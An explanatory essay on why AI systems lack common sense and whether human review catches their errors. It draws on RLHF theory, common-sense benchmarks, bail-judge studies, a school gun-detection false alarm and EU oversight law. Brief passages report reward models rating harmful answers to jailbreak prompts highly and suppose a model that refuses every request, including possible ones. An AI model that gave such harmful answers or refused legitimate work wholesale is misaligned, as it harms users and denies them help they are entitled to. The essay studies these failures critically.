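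Warmerdam showed a screenshot from a demonstration of a PayPal chatbot. A customer wrote, "I got scammed," and the chatbot replied, "Great." Warmerdam guessed that its designers had never considered that a customer might write this. His employer at the time, Rasa, made chatbots that recognize only the kinds of request their programmers have listed, with many examples of each. This prevents rambling conversations, but the chatbot will not recognize a report of a scam if its programmers did not think to list it.

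Abstention requires less foresight. A chatbot can ask the customer to rephrase, or pass the message to an employee, even if nobody expected a message about a scam. It still needs some sign that the message fits nothing on its list, and there may be none if the classifier matches the message to a listed category with high confidence. Abstention doesn't give the model common sense, but it can pass the case to a person who may have it.

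Developers can add a constraint each time they find a fault, and many faults are common enough to make this worthwhile. But a constraint is another written rule, so Kant's regress applies to it too. For example, a company that forbids its model to penalize experience will have to lift the ban when it recruits for a beginners' apprenticeship, and a person has to notice that the rule no longer fits.

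## Do large language models still lack common sense?

Developers can't write a constraint for everything people know, but people have already put much of what they know into writing. A large language model is a program that learns first by predicting such text and then from people's ratings of its answers. Both stages teach it some of the views people share, without anyone having to list them.

### What prediction absorbs

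In the first stage, the model gives a probability to each word that might come next in a text. (Strictly, it works with pieces of words.) Its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word the writer actually used. Suppose that a share *q* of the writers who begin a certain sentence continue it with "drive", and the rest with "walk". If the model gives "drive" a probability of *p*, its average penalty is

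−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *p* = *q*. If 70% of the writers chose "drive", an ideal model gives it a probability of 70%, so its predictions reflect the writers' disagreement as well as their agreement.

However, it captures how often people write something, which can differ greatly from how many believe it. People seldom write what everyone knows. Cyc's staff had to spell out that Wellington outlived Napoleon because the encyclopedia's writers had left it unstated. Similarly, many people have written that it is lazy to drive a very short distance, but hardly anyone has written that a car must be at the car wash to get washed. A model can still learn this indirectly, because stories about car washes have cars in them, and that helps it predict the next word.

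### What ratings hide

A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number *r*, to these choices, and then adjust the language model to produce answers with a high reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

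P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If raters prefer *a* in 70% of comparisons, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Ten raters could produce that 70% in different ways. Each might lean mildly toward *a* and pick it seven times out of ten, or seven might always pick *a* and the other three never pick it. The gap is 0.85 either way. If everyone leans mildly toward *a*, a company can give all its users *a* and nobody will mind much, but if the raters are split, three users in ten get an answer they would always reject.

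*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's data. Its hypothetical example is a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. Most of the students who rate it come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grant out, which harms the students who need it.

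Suppose that 80% of the raters are well off and lose 1 point of benefit when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. The average benefit of mentioning it is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2

The chatbot should therefore mention the grant. But raters chose the answer without it in 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The gap would still be 1.39 if the poorer students gained a thousand points, because raters only pick an answer and cannot indicate how much it matters to them.

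With more than two answers, the reward model's ranking can also depend on which answers the developers include. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair equally often and the data are unlimited, the model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the others. Suppose three of five raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. B ranks first, with an average of 70% to A's 60%, but if the developers leave out C, A ranks first because three of the five raters prefer it to B.

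| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **B** | **40%** | **–** | **100%** | **70%** |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. If the developers had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have gotten the highest reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can recover the average benefit in every case. They add that ignoring the strength of people's preferences is not always bad, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

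Their experiment used a public dataset in which raters had picked the more helpful answer in some pairs and the more harmless one in others. They gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness ratings and 25.1% for one trained on both.

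Their remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of rewards for each answer, so that developers can judge an answer by the low end of its range. One version reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. Developers can also see from a wide range that raters may disagree about an answer, which they could not see from a single number.

### Moral verdicts and written principles

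*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), by Jiang and co-authors, introduced Delphi, a language model meant to learn moral consensus directly from people's judgments of everyday situations. These judgments came from existing sources, including online forums. A user could type in a situation and receive a verdict.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical response, objects that some of these judgments were not about morality. It mainly argues that Delphi can only approximate the moral views of the people whose judgments it learned from. People revise their morals through debate and dissent, and an average of existing opinions cannot replace that. A Delphi trained on the judgments of a slaveholding town would have approved of slavery and given the few abolitionists little weight. A high accuracy score would not answer this objection if the test verdicts came from the same people as the training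 verdicts. The asthma rule likewise passed its test on patients from the same hospitals as its training data.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since published documents that describe how they want their models to make decisions. In its 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic favors good judgment over strict rules in most matters, because rules cannot cover every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. The company acknowledges that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons of mass destruction.

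OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on an order of authority. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Developers and users can change many default behaviors, and OpenAI wants the model to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording.

Kant's regress applies to both documents. Instructing a model to use judgment does not give it judgment, since it still has to recognize which cases call for an exception. Only tests can show whether its training has taught it to do so.

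### Older tests and a survey of models

In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on pronouns, now called the Winograd schemas. One sentence reads, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Readers know at once that "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. Since the two versions differ by a single word, Levesque hoped that a program would need knowledge of objects and containers to get both right. By about 2019, language models with extra training were scoring around 90%, close to the human level, and researchers came to consider the challenge defeated.

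*BrainBench* (2026) reports that leading models now also perform about as well as people on most later common-sense tests, though it is unclear whether those tests measure reasoning or the matching of familiar patterns.

Nguyen and colleagues also object to such tests because the designers decide which answers are correct, yet when other people relabel the questions, they contradict up to a quarter of those answers. The researchers therefore gave 35 models the survey that Whiting and Watts had used to measure agreement among people. A model scored well if it gave the same answers as most people and correctly predicted what most people would answer.

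Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, did better than 64.5% of the participants, while Claude 3 Opus, a leading model in 2024, did better than only about a third. Within a model family, a model ten times larger scored 8.6 points higher on average. How much users liked a model had no clear relationship with its score.

Most of these models are now several generations old, though the list includes GPT-5. The survey also contains many aphorisms and opinions, on which a low score doesn't necessarily indicate stupidity. Claude 3 Opus lost credit for disagreeing that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", but nine of the 21 people who rated the statement also disagreed, and the model correctly predicted that most people would agree. Nearly all the models scored better on facts and on statements about the physical world.

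The researchers also used each model to imitate a whole population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 90%, they treated this as 90% of an imaginary crowd agreeing. They compared how widely shared each statement was in the imaginary crowd and among real people. Scores from two random halves of the real participants had a correlation of 0.60. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with people's. GPT-3.5 reached 0.33, but the newer GPT-4o reached only 0.13.

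Nguyen and colleagues think training on ratings is a likely reason many models give nearly all-or-nothing answers. This fits the mathematics of the two training stages, because an ideal predictor reproduces a 70–30 split in what people write, whereas a system that simply maximizes reward always gives the 70% answer. Such a model may identify the majority view correctly but be a poor guide to how many people hold it.

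### SimpleBench

Since 2024, SimpleBench has tested models on questions that ordinary people find fairly easy. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including some trick questions. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. Models are instructed to pick the most realistic answer, and they answer each question five times.

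Nine people set SimpleBench's human baseline of 83.7%. The introduction to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that they outperformed every model tested, including the highest-scoring one, Claude Fable, at 81.9%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a web browser company, reports a later table, copied on September 8, 2026, in which two models scored above the human baseline.

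| Model | Date of the table | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2025 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | November 2025 | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 83.6% |
| **Nine people** | **–** | **83.7%** |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |

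Tabbit labels its copy of the scores unverified, and they contradict SimpleBench's introduction. But the introduction has been out of date before. In November 2025, it still listed o1-preview as one of 13 models tested, with a score of 41.7%, while the table below it covered 51 models and showed Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. The September figures are therefore plausible, although SimpleBench's text does not confirm them.

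The human baseline is too imprecise to show whether people or the leading models are ahead. The nine people answered 25 questions each, or 225 in all. Even if every answer were independent, the range of chance error around their score of 83.7% would run from about 79% to 89%, and all the leading models fall inside it. GPT-4o did hardly better than guessing, so models have improved greatly on the same kind of question. On SimpleBench, ordinary people easily beat the best models at everyday reasoning in 2024, but they no longer do.

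### Walking to the car wash

In early 2026, a question spread online that many good models got wrong. A user who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The sensible answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports a February test by Opper, a company that sells access to such models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain why.

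On the first try, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive", according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. Opper then asked every model ten times. Five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. The Llama and Mistral models, and most of the Claude models, were never right.

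Opper also had a survey company ask 10,000 people the question, and only 71.5% said "drive". Some of the others may have tapped a button without thinking, or imagined someone who only wanted to ask about prices. Opper concluded that people did better than 48 of the 53 models. The correct count is 46, because two models that were right eight times out of ten also beat the human average.

GPT-5's score of seven out of ten is similar to people's, but similar scores can have different consequences. If three in ten help desk employees would give the wrong advice, a colleague may well overhear and correct them. A model that always answers "walk" gives the same bad advice to every customer, and asking again does not help.

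IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes AI skeptics who took the result as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent. One riddle can't support such a general conclusion, especially a riddle that 2,850 in 10,000 people failed. But the result does show that models could handle much harder problems and still miss something most people notice.

The failure lasted at least into the spring. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* recorded 22 votes for walking and 12 for driving. The poll is undated, but it includes GPT-5.4 Mini, a small model from no earlier than March. Later polls are hard to interpret because the question is now famous. In another Opper poll, the model Sonar Pro correctly chose to take the car and cited the car wash test itself, so its answer might come from reasoning about cars or from finding the solution online.

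### Knowledge that goes unused

These models could presumably all explain that a car wash washes cars. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Heejin Jo (2026), an independent researcher, tried to find out what would make a model use this knowledge. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question under six conditions, 20 times each.

| What Jo added to the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
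| Nothing | 0% |
| A role for the model to play | 0% |
| Facts about the user's car and where it was parked | 30% |
| An instruction to set out the situation and task before answering | 85% |
| The same instruction and the facts | 95% |
| Everything together | 100% |

Once the model had written down that the task was to wash a car, its answer usually took into account that the car had to come along. The facts about the car helped less, although they were more directly about the missing object. With 20 trials per condition, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap as large as 30% to 85% is unlikely to be chance. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), argues that such an instruction becomes less effective among the many others in a real product.

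Wu, Xue and colleagues wrote 1,145 questions for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a larger study that appeared in July. The questions resemble ordinary planning problems but have an impossible premise. In some, a tool lacks a property it needs, as when someone carries water in a slotted spoon. Others involve lighting a lighter 50 meters under water, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The questions also contain numbers that can lead the model to start calculating.

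Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, identified the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight models did so in less than 30%. The models did worse on questions that contained more numbers.

These percentages do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues generated many versions of each question and kept those that had fooled a strong model. They acknowledge that the test is designed to expose weaknesses. They also give no human score, and the car wash survey suggests that people might not score close to 100%.

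Models often noticed the problem and carried on anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this in 44.0% of all cases. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing the trap, but they left out the cases where it recognized the trap and refused. Including those cases lowers the figure to at most 62%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7, calculated the same way, is at most 20%.

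The researchers retested four models on cases of this kind, either pointing out the problem or asking about the relevant fact on its own. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. They conclude that the models have common sense but fail to apply it. But the models had already noticed the problem in these cases, so their correct answers are not surprising. The researchers did not retest the cases in which a model noticed nothing, which made up 31.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and about 60% of DeepSeek-R1's.

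In another experiment, which covers those cases too, the researchers gave two models the whole test again with an instruction to check first whether the task was possible. Both improved substantially, which is better evidence that the models already had much of the knowledge. But every question in the test has an impossible premise, so a model that rejected every request would score 100%, even though it would also refuse a customer's strange but possible request. The researchers would need to include such requests to find out whether the instruction improves judgment or only makes the models reject more requests.

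If their conclusion holds up, the models lack judgment in Kant's sense more than they lack facts. They have information about what a car wash is for, but their answers do not always give it more weight than the distance. This is still artificial stupidity, because information a model did not use does not help the person who walks to the car wash on its advice.

### Will better models close the gaps?

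Researchers call this pattern of ability "jagged". For example, systems that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad read analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in AIHumanBench's *AI vs. Human Cognition in 2026* (2026).

One explanation is that the systems need explicit knowledge, which people write down in a form that programs can check and reason with, as Cyc's staff did. An employee can read and correct a written fact, which is hard to do with the billions of numbers inside a language model. A written rule that a car wash needs a car could also block the bad answer every time, however a customer phrased the question.

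The prompt experiments are evidence against explicit knowledge as the main remedy. Jo's model did better when it had to state the goal than when it received extra facts, and the models that Wu and colleagues questioned again could mostly supply the missing fact themselves. More facts would not help a model that doesn't use the relevant one. This evidence is limited, though, because Jo's extra facts did not include the crucial one, that the car has to be at the car wash.

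Another view is that the gaps will close as models improve, and the record so far supports it fairly well. Models solved the Winograd schemas within a decade, and the best score on SimpleBench rose from about 42%, half the human baseline, to the human level in about two years. Even on the questions that Wu and colleagues selected for difficulty, Claude Opus 4.7 scored ten points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier.

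Progress has been less steady from one model to the next. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, avoided 14.4% of the traps, compared with 23.8% for the older DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, got the car wash question right every time, while GPT-5 did not. A company that switches to a newer model therefore can't assume that the new model has better common sense in every respect.

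Researchers look for questions that current language models get wrong and publish those. The fact that they have always found new tests that the models fail is therefore weaker evidence of missing common sense than it seems. If they searched as hard for questions that people get wrong, they would find plenty of those too. A fairer comparison would use questions that nobody had chosen to fool models or people.

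The best models now match a small group of people on short everyday puzzles, but professional judgment looks harder for them. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page reports results from a test of 60 programming tasks in which a model has to find hidden risks and recognize when technically correct code should not be released. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest, with 50.6%. GPT-6 Astra, which is level with people on SimpleBench, scored 31.1%, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%. Surge AI designed and ran the test, and the scores would be more informative alongside those of experienced engineers. But the tasks resemble automated decisions more closely than riddles do, because a programmer at work gets no hint that there is a catch.

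## Does human review supply the missing judgment?

If a model can miss what any competent person would notice, the obvious safeguard is to have a person check its decisions. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the classic example, which the psychologist Paul Meehl gave in 1954. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula fitted to his habits predicts that he will go this Friday. An observer who knows that he has just broken his leg rightly overrules the prediction.

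Meehl did not conclude that people should overrule formulas whenever they see fit. Suppose that Glotz stays at home on ten Fridays out of 100, two of them because of a broken leg. A formula that always predicts the cinema is right 90 times. An observer who overrules it only on the two broken-leg Fridays is right 92 times. A second observer also overrules it on ten other Fridays, because Glotz looks tired or it is raining. If these hunches are no better than chance, Glotz stays at home on about one of those ten. The second observer then gains one correct prediction and loses nine, and so is right 84 times, fewer than the formula, despite knowing about the leg.

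For a yes-or-no prediction, overruling a formula improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. Meehl therefore wanted somebody to record how often a clinician who says "This one is different" turns out to be right.

### Formulas against experts

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared a formula with two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board. He scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had ever held a job, and predicted success for anyone with at least ten points. The formula was correct for 86% of the men it expected to succeed and 51% of those it expected to fail. One psychiatrist was correct for 85% of the men expected to succeed and 30% of those expected to fail, and the other for 80% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the formula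 made a prediction for every man.

Later research mostly supports Burgess. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behavior and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. By Recht's count of its 136 comparisons, formulas were clearly better in 46%, the two were about equal in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%.

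Recht thinks the scoring method almost guarantees this result. For people with identical records, the forecast with the smallest squared error is their group's actual rate, as with the asthmatics in the invented hospital. A formula estimates that rate from past cases. As long as the future resembles the past, nobody working from the same records can beat a good formula on average.

The argument assumes that the person and the formula have the same information and the question has only a few possible answers. Glotz's broken leg is not in the formula's data. The studies of formulas and experts therefore do not rule out a useful role for a reviewer who has information the formula lacks, provided the reviewer can distinguish a fact that justifies overriding the formula, such as a broken leg, from one that does not, such as a rainy evening.

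### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant on factors such as age and past convictions, and recommended release or detention. The judges also saw facts that the algorithm did not use, including a description of the charges and any signs of mental illness. They overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

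The law required these judges to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, meaning missed court dates and new arrests before the case ended. A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants in 100, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge had kept some of those 80 in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less by chance, so the researchers could estimate the missing results from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

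Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The 2025 journal version repeats the main finding.

The more skilled judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the less skilled ones, and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. They had about as much experience, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent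 crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

An arrest does not prove a crime, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates. A more important limit is that the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The study is therefore strong evidence about quick reviews of paperwork, but weaker evidence about what judges could add with time to question the defendant.

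### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results.

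The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone beat the people, adding them made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One research team found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
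| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. People who can barely spot a fake review have little basis for deciding which of the AI's verdicts to reject.

This is encouraging for the narrow job of catching artificial stupidity, because almost anyone is better than the uniform firm's line at judging whether a customer is 312 cm tall. The same employee might well be worse than the line at estimating a seven-year-old's height, and would do harm by adjusting every order. The firm should send its staff the orders that an outlier check stops and let the rest go through.

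Only three of the experiments tested such a division of labor, giving people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and three are too few to show a reliable benefit. Far more experiments showed people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, but neither made a significant difference. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's models. If the pattern still holds, having people review every decision will do harm more often as models improve.

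Recent work on courts also finds that people do not reliably follow good advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of AI in judicial decisions, reports that several recent studies found that people often override algorithms. In one older laboratory experiment it covers, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did much worse than the algorithm. A study of sentencing found that a defendant's race and employment helped predict when judges would depart from the advice, which suggests that prejudice explains some of these departures.

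People also follow bad advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

The form of the advice also affects judges' decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions had not. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences of a decision. A judge who releases someone on official advice can presumably expect less blame if the person commits a crime.

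Elections had a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. Reviewers may agree with a model because they fear blame, whether or not the model is right.

### How organizations lose judgment

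*Artificial stupidity and coping strategies* (2024), an article in the management journal *Organizational Dynamics*, uses "artificial stupidity" in an organizational sense. There it covers the mistakes and disasters that can follow when AI suppresses or demobilizes the people it was supposed to help. The article distinguishes two types:

- **Replacement** means that AI takes over entirely from human effort and intelligence. The organization loses human sensitivity and knowledge particular to the firm, and cannot cope with extreme situations.
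- **Enslavement** means that people still work with the AI, but it dehumanizes, suppresses or alienates them.

Robodebt came close to replacement, since it left claimants to find the scheme's errors. "Enslavement" is a strong word for an office worker who clicks "approve" all day, but it draws attention to the lack of judgment in practice, which an organization chart would hide by showing a reviewer.

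American immigration officers may have been in this position. They used a risk tool to help decide whom to detain, and in June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release for anyone. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to overrule its recommendations to detain, even though these were now much more common. Their supervisors, who provided a second layer of review, became more likely to reverse the officers' decisions to release.

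People may also lose the ability to judge. Aristotle held that we acquire practical judgment by using it, and Kant similarly said that judgment "can be practised only". Routine decisions about loans, job applicants and staff rotas provide much of that practice. If software makes these decisions, employees will have less experience to draw on when they face an unusual case.

One objection is that a rejected loan applicant cares about getting a fair decision, not about the loan officer's development, so the bank should use the software if it is fairer. People can also practice judgment elsewhere, for example in bringing up children. These are good replies to someone who wants to keep routine work for its own sake, but they are less convincing when the bank relies on its staff to catch the software's mistakes, because practicing judgment elsewhere doesn't teach them to recognize a bad loan.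 Recht adds that following mechanical rules is drudgery and can make people complacent.

A bank could check whether its staff are losing skill by testing how well they decide without the model, once before adopting it and again a year later. It could also have them decide some cases before seeing the model's answer, which would keep them in practice and make their errors more independent of the model's.

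### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, four students were waiting for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. An Omnilert system that searches school camera images for guns flagged one of them, Taki Allen, who was holding a bag of Doritos. Police arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched him.

Several people had looked at the picture by then. An Omnilert spokesperson told CBS News, for *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*, that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company had "verified" it before forwarding it. The rest of the sequence comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025):

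| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert | Sent the alert to the school system |
| 7:05–7:06 | The school system's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a school safety official from the county police | Reviewed the alert and canceled it |
| 7:17 | The principal | Reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct |
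| 7:23 | The first police officer | Arrived to look for "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The school system's reviewers correctly canceled the alert within two minutes. The failure came afterward, when the principal passed it on. The Banner's *IG says no bias found after AI tool said student had a gun* reports that fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Most did not need to act, because the school system notifies other staff only to keep them informed. But anyone who sees a possible gun on a screen can call the police, and the principal did so without knowing about the cancellation, as The Banner reported earlier. Omnilert says everyone who received the alert was also told of the cancellation, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

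The message also became more alarming as people passed it on. Omnilert had flagged something that might be a gun, but the officers went to find a person with a weapon. A call back to the three reviewers would have stopped the response. The procedure should have required that call, or allowed only the reviewers to send for the police.

People still disagree about why the software got it wrong. Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Maryland's inspector general for education concluded the movement of Allen's hand set off the alert, and found no racial bias. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part, since Allen is Black. Allen said the picture looked like a bag of chips. The four students sued Omnilert, the school, its principal and the police on November 17, 2026, according to EssentiallySports' *Did an AI Weapons Detection System at a Baltimore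 County High School* (2026).

According to the inspector general, the system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a police response. Reviewers who dismiss 99 alerts in 100 may find it hard to look at the next one carefully. They also see only what the software flags, so they can correct false alarms but can't catch a gun the software misses. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) describes a January 2025 shooting in which a student killed a schoolmate at a Nashville high school that used Omnilert's system. The system sent no alert because the gun was out of its cameras' view.

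### What the law asks

European law relies heavily on human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

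The word "solely" seems to let a company easily avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as street cameras with face recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

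These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He thinks the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and shifts the blame to the staff who operate them. He proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case before an agency could use the algorithm.

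The bail study supports Green's claim about people's abilities, since nine in ten judges made things worse, but his opponents can point to the remaining judges, who improved things. An agency could measure its reviewers, as Meehl suggested, and let only those who do it well overrule the algorithm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly treats oversight as a problem of organizational design. Measuring reviewers does not really contradict Green, who asks for just such evidence. His opponents differ from him mainly over whether an agency may start using the algorithm before it has that evidence.

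Another reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who has lost a welfare benefit may want a person to listen and give reasons, and Recht points out that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no score measures. This is a good argument for a right of appeal, but it gives little support to review by an official who approves hundreds of decisions a day and never meets the people concerned.

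Green's criticism also applies less to review that is limited to absurd results. Most of the evidence against human reviewers comes from difficult predictions, such as who will miss a court date, which people make poorly with or without a computer. It is much easier to notice that a customer cannot be ten feet tall or that a student is holding a snack. Although EU law does not apply in Baltimore County, the reviewers there did what an overseer under Article 14 is supposed to do. They looked at the output, disregarded it and canceled the alert, but the police still came.
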